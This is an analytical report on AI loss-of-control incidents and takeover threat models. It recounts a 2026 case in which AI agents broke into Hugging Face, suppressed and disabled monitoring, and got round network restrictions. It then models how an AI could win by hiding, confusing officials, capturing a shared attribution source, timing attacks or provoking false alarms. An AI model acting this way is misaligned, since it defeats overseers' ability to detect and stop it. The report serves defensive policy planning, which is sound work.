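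The months after the Hugging Face incident show how institutions responded to a warning about AI agents. The table counts days from 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Where the date of an action is unclear, the table uses the date of a report about it.

| Day | Date | Kind of action | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 July | Containment | OpenAI tightens control of its hacking tests while it repairs the flaws |
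| 2 | 23 July | Proposed rule | House members have unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous models |
| 14 | 4 August | Inquiry | Fifteen Republican state attorneys general are questioning OpenAI |
| 28 | 18 August | Pause | OpenAI says it has paused some of its training for two weeks |
| 36 | 26 August | Inquiry | OpenAI publishes its incident report |
| 47 | 6 September | Inquiry | California's attorney general has opened an investigation |
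| 66 | 25 September | Pause | OpenAI has announced a much broader pause for its most capable models |
| 70 | 29 September | Voluntary promise | Six technology executives sign a safety accord with President Trump |
| 118 | 16 November | Lawsuit | California sues OpenAI |
| 136 | 4 December | Binding rule | Congress has still passed no law in response |

Containment was the fastest response. Hugging Face cut off the intruder without waiting to learn who it was, so the break-in had been over for eight days by the time of the announcement. OpenAI announced its first steps together with the disclosure. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, it imposed strict controls on vulnerability testing, began a joint investigation with Hugging Face and gave Hugging Face access to its models to help the company improve its defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours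 that may usually take weeks* reports that OpenAI also informed law enforcement and other authorities.

These steps dealt with the known routes but did not end the problem. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Quick containment can leave defenders wrongly believing that the danger has passed.

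*Pauses* took longer and were partial at first. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped training meant to prepare its latest models for release. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, which was day 38. The second pause covered nearly all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. Press accounts disagree about what caused it. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round network restrictions on 20 September. If that was the cause, OpenAI reacted within five days. It may have been faster this time because of practice, public attention or stronger evidence that its earlier measures were inadequate.

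OpenAI needed nobody's permission for either pause, so a lack of legal authority does not explain why the first took weeks. A company that pauses loses money and may lose its lead over competitors. In the earlier calculation, *C* is large for the company, while most of *L* falls on other people. A company can therefore set its threshold for acting higher than the public would want, even when it assesses the danger honestly.

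Inquiries began within two weeks, but they mostly produced requests for information. On day 3, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a report, but it didn't say when. By day 14, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) described state and federal scrutiny as mounting. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, later opened an investigation that drew on OpenAI's report, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

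The California investigation went furthest. By early September, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). He sued OpenAI in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI replied in a statement that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had been transparent and would continue to cooperate (quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over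 Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, but filing the suit does not impose them. By day 118, even the most determined official inquiry had put no new legal limit on the company. If the allegation about documents is true, an ordinary company slowed a state government for weeks with a letter.

*Binding rules* were the slowest, although proposals appeared almost at once. The House "kill switch" bill was public by day 2 (Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Within days, six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, according to a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. By day 51, OpenAI itself was asking Congress for mandatory national rules (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A week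 later, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill in September, but the warning was not their only reason. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, passes on a report that their main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. This fits Betts's view that leaders act once several warnings have accumulated. In the autumn, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if there is a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that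 none of the incidents disclosed by then had caused that much harm.

By December the proposals had multiplied, but the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which could become law. It described September's accord as largely a set of voluntary measures. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main House bill was being rewritten and might go ahead without its Republican co-author. House members had also founded an AI safety caucus meant to assess future incidents quickly.

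Voting rules explain part of the delay. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks those numbers would be hard to reach at the current level of concern (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). The Democrats will have 56 senators and 259 representatives when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so an override would also need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. An AI trying to block such a law would only have to influence a few dozen people who already had reasons to vote against it.

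Governments can act much faster when they already have the power they need. On 29 October, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials regarded a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, as a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues record that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies 25 days later. The department didn't need a vote in Congress to do this. But its agents had already spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, and it took a public scandal to make officials use their authority.

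The legislative delay is weak evidence about the last days before a takeover, because nobody died in the Hugging Face incident and most lawmakers did not think they were in an emergency. They would surely not spend 136 days discussing bills if they believed that an AI was about to seize power. The delay is much better evidence about the covert phase, when the warnings would look like those of July 2026 and governments would still have time to give themselves new powers. If governments don't do so then, they will have to rely on their existing powers in the emergency, and on whatever companies choose to do with their own machines.

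## Preparations that shorten the response

Governments and companies can shorten their response to an emergency by deciding in advance who must report an incident, who may order a shutdown without asking anyone else, and how officials will reach one another if they no longer trust the telephones. By late 2026, some of these preparations had become law and others were still only proposals. Preparation can do little to speed up the inspection of thousands of computers.

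### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, *Recital 115* of the AI Act calls for reports "without undue delay", and a code of practice sets deadlines in days. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but reporting is mandatory. The deadlines below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

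| Rules | Deadline | What starts the count |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that such an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
| California and New York | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
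| EU code | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |

These deadlines reduce the time it takes to spread a warning, but not the time it takes to detect an incident, and the EU's deadline starts running only after attribution. On 20 July, OpenAI recognised its own agents in the Hugging Face break-in. Under the code's five-day rule, its report would have been due on 25 July, 14 days after the breach began and 73 days after the first known probing. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so the rule would have saved no time. A five-day limit would have mattered more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited at least ten days before writing to the agency, but reports under the code go to European authorities and the victim was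 in Australia.

New York's wording is the hardest to evade, because a company cannot postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. Lawyers could still argue about when a company "learns" something that one employee saw and dismissed, as OpenAI's staff did with the alert on 27 June.

A company might also argue that it has nothing to report. Under both state laws, loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is also reportable, but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category that could cover a hidden takeover is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and the agents made little effort to hide from OpenAI, so neither law would probably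 have required a report.

The penalties are modest. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The laws also may not last. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes both states' rules as possible prime targets for the Trump administration's campaign against state AI regulation.

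A report that arrives on time may not go beyond the office that receives it. The public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and New York's are exempt too. Both states let officials share reports with other authorities but do not require it. California's first anonymised summary is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report to California would have. Secrecy protects details that attackers could use, but it also keeps a warning from becoming common knowledge. Officials could tell other governments the same day that a serious report had come in and withhold the technical details, which would preserve most of the protection.

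Both laws also give the public a way to report incidents, which could speed up detection. Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery shows why this matters. But the state offices must review the companies' reports, while they can choose whether to review the public's.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. In a statement a day later, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

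Such a channel could shorten attribution, which delayed the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. In the earlier example, officials put the odds at 50% for China, 30% for a rogue AI and 20% for terrorists. If Beijing could prove its innocence, for instance by sharing records of the same attack on its own systems, the chance of a rogue AI would rise to 60%. A response aimed at the AI would then only break even with general precautions, so officials would still have no clear best option. But they would no longer have a reason to mobilise against China, which was the most dangerous mistake they could make.

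The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after diplomatic messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken many hours to arrive. Operators tested it around the clock. The US and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way. It would save time only if someone with authority answered and the two sides had already agreed what evidence to show each other. Without that evidence, each government would have little reason to believe the other's denial, because a guilty party would deny responsibility too.

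### Emergency plans

A plan shortens the decision because people can debate what justifies a shutdown before they need one. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, so even a good plan becomes less useful as the critical window passes.

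Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) address the missing thresholds in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They argue that without a shared definition, officials may raise the alarm over minor events and miss early signs of serious ones. They propose three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
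- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity dies out.

The scheme separates deviation from the bounded kind by the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as a national one. That gives officials a number to cite, but it measures harm already done. An AI quietly preparing a takeover might do almost no visible damage, so it would count as a deviation until very late. The scheme also leaves out gradual human disempowerment, so it barely covers an AI that rules people without killing them.

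Stix and colleagues advise operators to give an AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and to examine more strictly any use in weapons, infrastructure or AI research. Limiting access mostly slows the AI down, but it also makes an emergency response faster to carry out, because there is less access to revoke. Stix and colleagues also expect that advanced AIs may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access, which would gradually undo the benefit with the users' consent.

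*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme for choosing a response. It sets aside cases in which regaining control is impossible, since no response would help, and sorts the rest by cause and severity.

| Severity | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches and compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
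| Class 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks | Closing networks, cutting off computing power, acting with other countries |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries | Shutting down power and production at catastrophic cost |

Circuit-breakers are suited to accidents. Like the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, they interrupt a process that is moving too fast and let people restart it quickly. If an AI is fighting back, people escalate step by step, with approval from higher levels for each step, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas escalation needs the kind of authority that governments reserve for national security.

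Somebody still has to decide whether the AI is an opponent, which brings back part of the attribution problem. A hostile AI would gain from making its actions look like an accident, because people restart systems quickly after an accident. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories overlap and suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete, which would limit the damage from guessing wrong. The largest shutdowns are harder to decide on, because he wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders one but admits that officials may not get it quickly. He suggests that operators might need standing instructions to act if they cannot reach the people in charge.

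He also recommends making shutdowns less harmful, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine. In the earlier calculation, an alarming report meant a 1.8% chance of a real takeover attempt, but a permanent shutdown with a harm of 100 was justified only if the chance was at least about 9%. If stockpiles and backup systems reduced that harm to 10, the threshold would fall to about 1%, and officials could act on the one report without waiting for better intelligence.

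These three documents are advice, and none of them gives anyone the power to act. By early December, Congress had not done so either.

### Acting before attribution

Some measures are worth taking whether the attacker is an AI, a foreign state or a criminal gang. Hugging Face's security team, for example, removed an intruder it could not identify. Operators can cut off the affected machines, replace stolen credentials, preserve logs, and have staff ready to run power stations and water plants by hand. Armed forces can require a second human confirmation for orders that are normally carried out automatically.

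In the earlier example, precautions worth 0.2 were better than a targeted response unless officials were more than 60% sure of the culprit. With the same payoffs for hitting the right or wrong culprit, precautions worth *v* put this threshold at (1 + *v*)/2, so raising *v* to 0.6 raises it to 80%. Well-prepared officials would therefore wait longer before accusing anyone, but they would lose much less by waiting, and an AI would gain less from keeping them unsure.

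Companies can already do most of this on their own systems. It is much harder across a whole economy, as the players in RAND's exercise found. Precautions can fail because the list of machines is out of date or because the AI controls the off switch. To prevent the second failure, Gruetzemacher wants switches that disconnect the system by default if somebody tampers with them. Precautions can also alarm a rival country, which may think that a government suddenly putting its armed forces on manual control is preparing for war. A prior agreement with Beijing about such steps would be at least as useful as a telephone line.

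### Reaching the right people

Backup communication lets warnings spread faster. The United States has long run a service that gives officials priority on crowded telephone networks, and a separate programme that links agencies by shortwave radio. Priority calling would have helped after the Hawaii alert, when congestion blocked emergency calls, but it still uses the public network. If an AI has compromised that network, officials need to use shortwave radio, send a courier or meet in person.

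Private messages are poor at creating common knowledge, so the backup should let everyone hear everyone else at once. A radio conference among 12 officials does this better than 12 separate couriers. The backup has to include the engineers who run the data centres as well as the ministers, but engineers seldom have a place in a government's emergency network. Equipment that nobody practises with can fail for trivial reasons, such as the forgotten password that delayed Hawaii's governor.

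To authenticate each other despite forged voices and faces, officials can exchange code words in person, carry physical keys that sign their messages, or call back on a number they already hold. In the earlier example, verifying six calls at 20 minutes each delayed a decision by two hours. At one minute each, the delay would be six minutes. Nuclear forces have used codes for decades to verify orders, but in 2025 an impostor posing as Marco Rubio was able to contact foreign ministers through ordinary messages.

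Authentication proves only who is speaking, so an official whom an AI has misled for months can pass every check and sincerely repeat the AI's false reassurances. Strict checks can also shut out a stranger with a true warning, so an emergency network needs someone whose job is to listen to people who can't pass them.

### Trusted AI for decision-makers

Buterin proposes giving decision-makers loyal AIs of their own, which could help them believe a warning sooner. He argues that if the important events all fall within one election cycle, it may be enough to equip politicians, civil servants, and the programmers and others who make decisions inside companies. Such an AI might compare a new report with an official's own records and point out that two supposedly independent sources share an origin.

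Many of these people already consult AIs, but those AIs are still some way from what he proposes. Most belong to large developers, and one of those developers' models might be attempting the takeover. A defensive AI for ministers would need to run on hardware they control, come from a different developer than the systems it checks, and have no power to act. Testers could give it disguised versions of past incidents to see whether it played them down, although a capable and dishonest model might recognise the test.

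A government that bought the same tool for every official would give an AI a single target. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defences and turn them to its own use. Giving officials different tools avoids this, but the tools may give conflicting answers, and officials would then spend time deciding which to trust. The proposal is most useful for sorting a flood of messages quickly and least useful for judging whether AI systems can be trusted at all, a question officials should put to people who can inspect the machines.

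### The cost of a quick trigger

The faster people can order a drastic response, the less time they have to discover a mistake. Nuclear forces have faced this problem with missiles that take about half an hour to arrive.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had accidentally got onto the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

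On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. He later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

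The Americans in 1979 could combine quick, reversible steps with an independent check, and NORAD's officers had no reason to fear that anyone had tampered with their radars. By the same arithmetic as before, if a second source that is equally reliable and fails independently also raises the alarm, the chance of a real attempt rises from 1.8% to about 24%, enough to justify even the permanent shutdown. If the second source reports nothing, the chance drops to about 0.2%. An AI that has silenced the second source can therefore make a true warning look like a malfunction.

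Petrov's judgement is harder to learn from because no real nuclear attack occurred during the Cold War, so every officer who doubted an alarm turned out to be right. At Pearl Harbor, the officer who explained away the radar report used much the same reasoning and was wrong. Giving people discretion protects against false alarms but means missing some real ones, and the nuclear cases can't show how often that would happen.

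Nuclear commanders could also wait safely, because missiles on submarines would survive a first strike. Defenders against an AI can do so only while they can still respond effectively later, and the AI may be growing stronger in the meantime. However, shutting down a data centre is reversible, unlike launching a missile. The nuclear record supports demanding confirmation before irreversible acts, but it is a poor argument against brief shutdowns on thin evidence.

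Quick triggers also let an adversary provoke shutdowns. In the running example, officials who order a brief shutdown after every alarming report lose about 2.6 units a year to false alarms and prevent an average loss of about 47, if each shutdown works. If an adversary learns to cause such a report every week, officials lose 52 units a year to the shutdowns, more than the shutdowns save, and would be right to start ignoring the alarm. A hostile state might do this to damage a rival's economy, and an AI might do it to discredit the alarm before attempting a takeover. Defenders can limit the harm by shutting down only the affected systems and by changing or protecting the sensor that the adversary has learnt to set off.

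Requiring any two members of a group to agree on a shutdown reduces mistakes but slows the response slightly. Suppose five people can each order a shutdown, each would do so in 60% of real emergencies and 2% of false alarms, and they judge independently. If any one of them can act alone, they will shut the system down in 99% of real emergencies and almost 10% of false alarms. If two must agree, they will do so in 91% of real emergencies and 0.4% of false alarms. The advantage shrinks if all five rely on the same briefing, because an error or a lie in it would mislead them all.

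Emergency powers can also outlast their purpose. The German government suspended basic civil liberties by decree the day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, and the decree remained in force until the Nazi regime fell. A government with the power to close networks and data centres could silence its opponents by claiming that an AI had escaped, and an AI's human allies might ask for that power themselves. The usual safeguards are court review and an automatic expiry date. But an AI can wait for a known expiry date. Gruetzemacher also wants measures against a hostile AI to stay until people have verified that it is gone, which may take months. A compromise would be to let officials act alone for a few days, then require a court or legislature to examine the evidence before each extension. Defenders would then have to persuade a new group of people while the AI was still trying to mislead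 them.

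## Takeover time against response time, with numbers

Let *W* be the length of the critical window, *R* the response time without interference, and Δ the added delay. An AI that leaves people's information alone wins when *W* < *R*. One that confuses them wins when *W* < *R* + Δ. Confusion therefore changes the outcome only when

*R* < *W* < *R* + Δ.

If *R* is 10 days and confusion adds a delay Δ of 5 days, an AI that needs 2 days to take over succeeds without confusing anyone. An AI that needs 12 days succeeds only if it causes the confusion, and one that needs 60 days fails either way.

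Confusion changes the outcome only for plans that take between *R* and *R* + Δ days, so five days of confusion help only a plan that takes between 10 and 15 days. If deception also slows the AI by *s* days, the upper limit falls to *R* + Δ − *s*. With a three-day slowdown, confusion helps only plans that would otherwise take 10 to 12 days. A seven-day slowdown turns a 9-day takeover that would have succeeded into a 16-day one that fails.

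Takeover time and response time have to be measured from the same event. Attribution of the Hugging Face attack took 68 days from the first known probing, but only 11 from 9 July, when the attack itself began according to Fortune (2026). Measuring the takeover from the open attack but the response from the first probing would make the AI look much faster than it is.

### How security engineers make the comparison

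Security engineers have compared these two times for decades. Winn Schwartau set out the idea for computer networks in *Time-based security explained* (1998). A system is secure if its protection time, meaning how long its barriers delay an attacker, exceeds the total time defenders need to detect the attack and react. In the terms used here, protection time is *W*, and detection and reaction time together make up *R*.

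A later article by Schwartau applies the rule to a jewellery shop. The window breaks at once, so protection time is zero. The alarm takes a second to detect the break-in and the police take two minutes to arrive, which gives the thieves 121 seconds. Schwartau argues that nobody can measure the protection time of a computer network, so its owners should also assume it is zero and ask how much damage an intruder could do before they react. For an AI takeover, the matching question is how much the AI could make permanent in *R* days. If people could later take back everything the AI had gained, even a slow response would be enough.

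Good data on both times are rare. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, examined 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database of breaches. Only 150 records gave an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days. Five gave an exact time for the theft of data. Four records had both, and in all four the thieves finished first:

| Time to steal the data | Time to discovery |
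|---|---|
| 2 days | 15 days |
| 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 weeks | 1 month |
| 2 months | 1 year |

These cases show that thieves can finish before their victims notice anything, even when the theft takes weeks. We can't use them to estimate how often defenders win, because a database of breaches leaves out most of the attacks that defenders stopped in time.

Sandia Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a more detailed method, Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), for guarded sites such as nuclear plants. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes it as simple enough for a pocket calculator. The method divides an intruder's route into tasks, such as climbing a fence or forcing a door, and estimates the chance that guards arrive before the intruder finishes the last task.

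Suppose a sensor raises the alarm when the intruder still needs *T* minutes on average and the guards need *G*. Let *σ* be the combined standard deviation of the two times. The guards then arrive in time with a probability of about

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7(*T* − *G*)/*σ*)).

The chance that a sensor alerts the guards at all, *a*, is its chance of detecting the intruder multiplied by the chance that the message gets through. With three sensors along the route, the chance of interruption is

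*a*₁*q*₁ + (1 − *a*₁)*a*₂*q*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)*a*₃*q*₃.

*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives an example in which a saboteur needs 10.6 minutes to reach a vital component, the guards need 4 minutes, and messages get through 90% of the time.

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time the saboteur still needs | Chance that alerted guards arrive in time |
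|---|---|---|---|
| Camera outside | 30% | 7.6 minutes | Almost 100% |
| Outer door | 97% | 3.6 minutes | 13% |
| Inner door | 97% | 6 seconds | Almost 0% |

The guards interrupt the saboteur only 35% of the time, although they need less than half as long as he does. The two best sensors go off too late to help much. Raising the camera's chance of detection to 80% raises the chance of interruption to 75%, and halving the guards' response time raises it to 91%. By the same formula, guards who take 5 minutes instead of 4 would interrupt him 27% of the time, and guards who take 8 minutes only about 6%.

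Detection can also come too late in an AI takeover, because conclusive proof that an AI is seizing power may arrive only once it controls the weapons. Weaker evidence months earlier would have left time to act. EASI also assumes that the guards who arrive are strong enough to delay the intruder until help comes, which users must check separately. Comparing *W* and *R* likewise assumes that a timely response is strong enough to work.

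### Chances for windows of hours, weeks and months

Real response times vary too much to rely on a single value of *R*. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on computer failures, Štěpán Davidovič used simulations to show that average recovery times are a poor basis for decisions. It is better to estimate how likely the response is to come before the window closes.

The inputs below use times from earlier sections where available. "Open start" means the first detectable act is an obvious attack. "Quiet start" means that act is a trace somebody has to find, as in most of the covert phase.

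| Input | Value | Basis | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing, open start | 0 days | People notice an obvious attack at once | Assumed |
| Noticing, quiet start | 14 days | Median for all of Mandiant's intrusions in 2025 | Borrowed by analogy |
| Attribution | 7 days | Hugging Face attack, 13 to 20 July | Measured, in one case |
| Spreading the warning | 0 days | False alarms in Hawaii and at AP, which spread within minutes | Borrowed by analogy |
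| Decision | 1 day | Between about an hour (order to land all flights over the US, 2001) and 4 days (Silicon Valley Bank) | Borrowed by analogy |
| Execution | 2 days | Between 78 minutes and 6 days (CrowdStrike failure) | Borrowed by analogy |
| Added delay from confusion | 5 days | No measurement exists | Assumed |
| Added delay from hiding, quiet start | 108 days | Gap between Mandiant's medians for espionage (122 days) and for all intrusions (14) | Borrowed by analogy |
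| Length of the window | 6 hours, 3 weeks or 6 months | Chosen to cover fast software steps and slower scenarios | Assumed |

Without interference, the response takes 10 days after an open start and 24 after a quiet one. Interference lengthens these times to 15 and 137 days. The calculation treats them as medians, so half of all responses take longer.

It also needs a spread around each median. Delays cannot be negative and occasionally run very long, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable choice. Let *m* be the median response time including any added delay, and *w* the median window. If the two times are independent, the chance of takeover is

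Φ( ln(*m*/*w*) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the spreads of the response time and the window. Both spreads are assumed. With *s*₁ = 1.25, one response in ten takes more than five times the median. With *s*₂ = 0.85, one window in ten lasts more than three times the median.

| Median window | Open start, no interference | Open start, with confusion | Quiet start, no interference | Quiet start, with hiding and confusion |
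|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 weeks | 31% | 41% | 54% | 89% |
| 6 months | 3% | 5% | 9% | 43% |

These are the chances that an attempt succeeds if the AI has the means to complete it. They don't account for how likely an attempt is.

When the window lasts hours, the AI hardly needs to confuse anyone. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control may happen faster than people can decide what to do, and argues that the response should still work when detection is poor. In the six-hour case, the remaining defenses are mainly barriers and automatic switches installed beforehand.

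When the AI starts its takeover openly, five days of confusion raise its chance of success by 10 percentage points if it needs three weeks to finish, but by only 2 if it needs six months. People usually have this case in mind when they talk about an AI flooding the news or forging orders. It supports the argument from temporary dominance modestly at best.

Hiding helps the AI much more than causing confusion does. With a six-month window and a quiet start, interference raises its chance of taking over from 9% to 43%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 108-day delay in noticing the AI, and without the five days of confusion the chance would still be 42%. An AI that stays unnoticed for months has temporary information dominance in the sense used here, but it gets it by hiding rather than by confusing people.

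The 108 days are also the most doubtful number in the calculation. The stays in Kutscher's figures are long partly because spies used poorly monitored devices such as routers. An AI might find nowhere as poorly monitored in a data centre that its developer has learnt to watch. If hiding added only 30 days, the 43% would fall to 23%.

The chance of takeover also depends on how widely response times vary. In the data that Farhang and Grossklags collected, defenders discovered 23% of attacks within 20 days and 72% within 198 days. A lognormal curve through those two points has a spread of 1.75, wider than the 1.25 used here. With that spread, the chance of takeover after an open start and a six-month window rises from 3% to 7%, because very slow responses become more common and give a slow takeover time to succeed.

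Attribution takes 7 of the 10 days after an open start. If officials already had the authority to act without it, *R* would be 3 days, and the AI's chance with a three-week window would fall from 31% to 10%. Five days of confusion would raise that to 26%, but much of the confusion would be about who is responsible, which these officials would not need to know before acting. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants also named escalation thresholds agreed in advance as a priority.

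### Many responders and one shared delay

So far *R* has been the time one joint response takes. Many governments, companies and operators could act against an AI, and action by a few of them may be enough. According to Gruetzemacher, an advanced AI needs data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity to operate worldwide, so the owners of any of these could hurt it.

Suppose there are 50 such actors and any 5 are enough to stop the takeover. Each acts after an average of 10 days, independently of the others, and the times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an actor who has not acted yet is equally likely to do so on any given day. The fifth actor then moves after an average of

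10 × (1/50 + 1/49 + 1/48 + 1/47 + 1/46) ≈ 1.04 days.

The group responds ten times as fast as its typical member because it needs only its five quickest members to act. This advantage disappears if the response requires nearly everyone. The 25th member acts after about 7 days on average, and the 45th after about 22.

If all 50 actors wait 7 days for the same attribution before they begin, the fifth acts after about 8 days. With 500 actors, the fifth would act after 7.1 days. Getting the attribution in 3 days would cut the time to about 4 days, even with the original 50 actors.

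The shared wait is also the better target for an AI. If the actors are independent and the AI confuses 40 of them so thoroughly that they never act, the fifth of the remaining 10 to move would still do so after about six and a half days, which gains the AI 5.4 days. It could gain nearly as much by misleading only the one body that everybody is waiting for, so that the attribution takes 12 days instead of 7.

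The difference is even greater if the AI can capture a shared source. With 50 independent actors and a takeover that takes exactly 3 days, the chance that fewer than 5 act in time is about 0.14%. If all of them rely on one source, and there is a 10% chance that the AI controls it and can keep them waiting indefinitely, the chance of takeover is at least 10%, however many actors there are. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI similarly concluded in its incident report that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

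Defenders can keep a shared finding without depending on a single investigator. Suppose an investigation takes 7 days on average, again with an exponential distribution, and three teams work independently. The first finishes after an average of 2 days and 8 hours, and the fifth actor moves about a day later. This works only if the actors trust whichever team finishes first, and an AI could exploit that by planting a false finding early. Waiting for two teams to agree guards against this but raises the average wait to almost 6 days.

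The one-day result is optimistic in other ways. Under an exponential distribution, a few actors are ready to move almost immediately, but large organisations usually need some minimum time. If each needed at least 3 days for its lawyers and engineers, the fifth would act after 4 days. Actors who fear resisting alone also watch one another, so their response times are not independent. If everyone waits for someone else to go first, 50 actors may be no faster than one. But a visible early move can prompt the rest to act at once.

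### Where the comparison is too simple

The stages of a response overlap in practice, so adding up their lengths overstates the total time. Hugging Face cut off the intruding agents a week before anyone knew whose they were, and officials can draft an order while investigators are still tracing the attack. If the decision runs alongside attribution, the response after an open start takes 9 days instead of 10. If containment can also begin at once, and is enough to stop the AI, the response takes only the 2 days needed for execution.

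Gruetzemacher warns that people might lift containment while dormant copies of the AI survive on scattered devices. The response could then have to start again, so it would have no single finishing time.

The table also treats *W* and *R* as independent, as if the AI acted at a random time. An AI able to choose its timing would wait until people were slow to respond. Farhang and Grossklags open with a 2014 case in which an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own plane and landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. There is no sign that the co-pilot planned around those hours, but an AI with access to staff calendars could plan around similar gaps.

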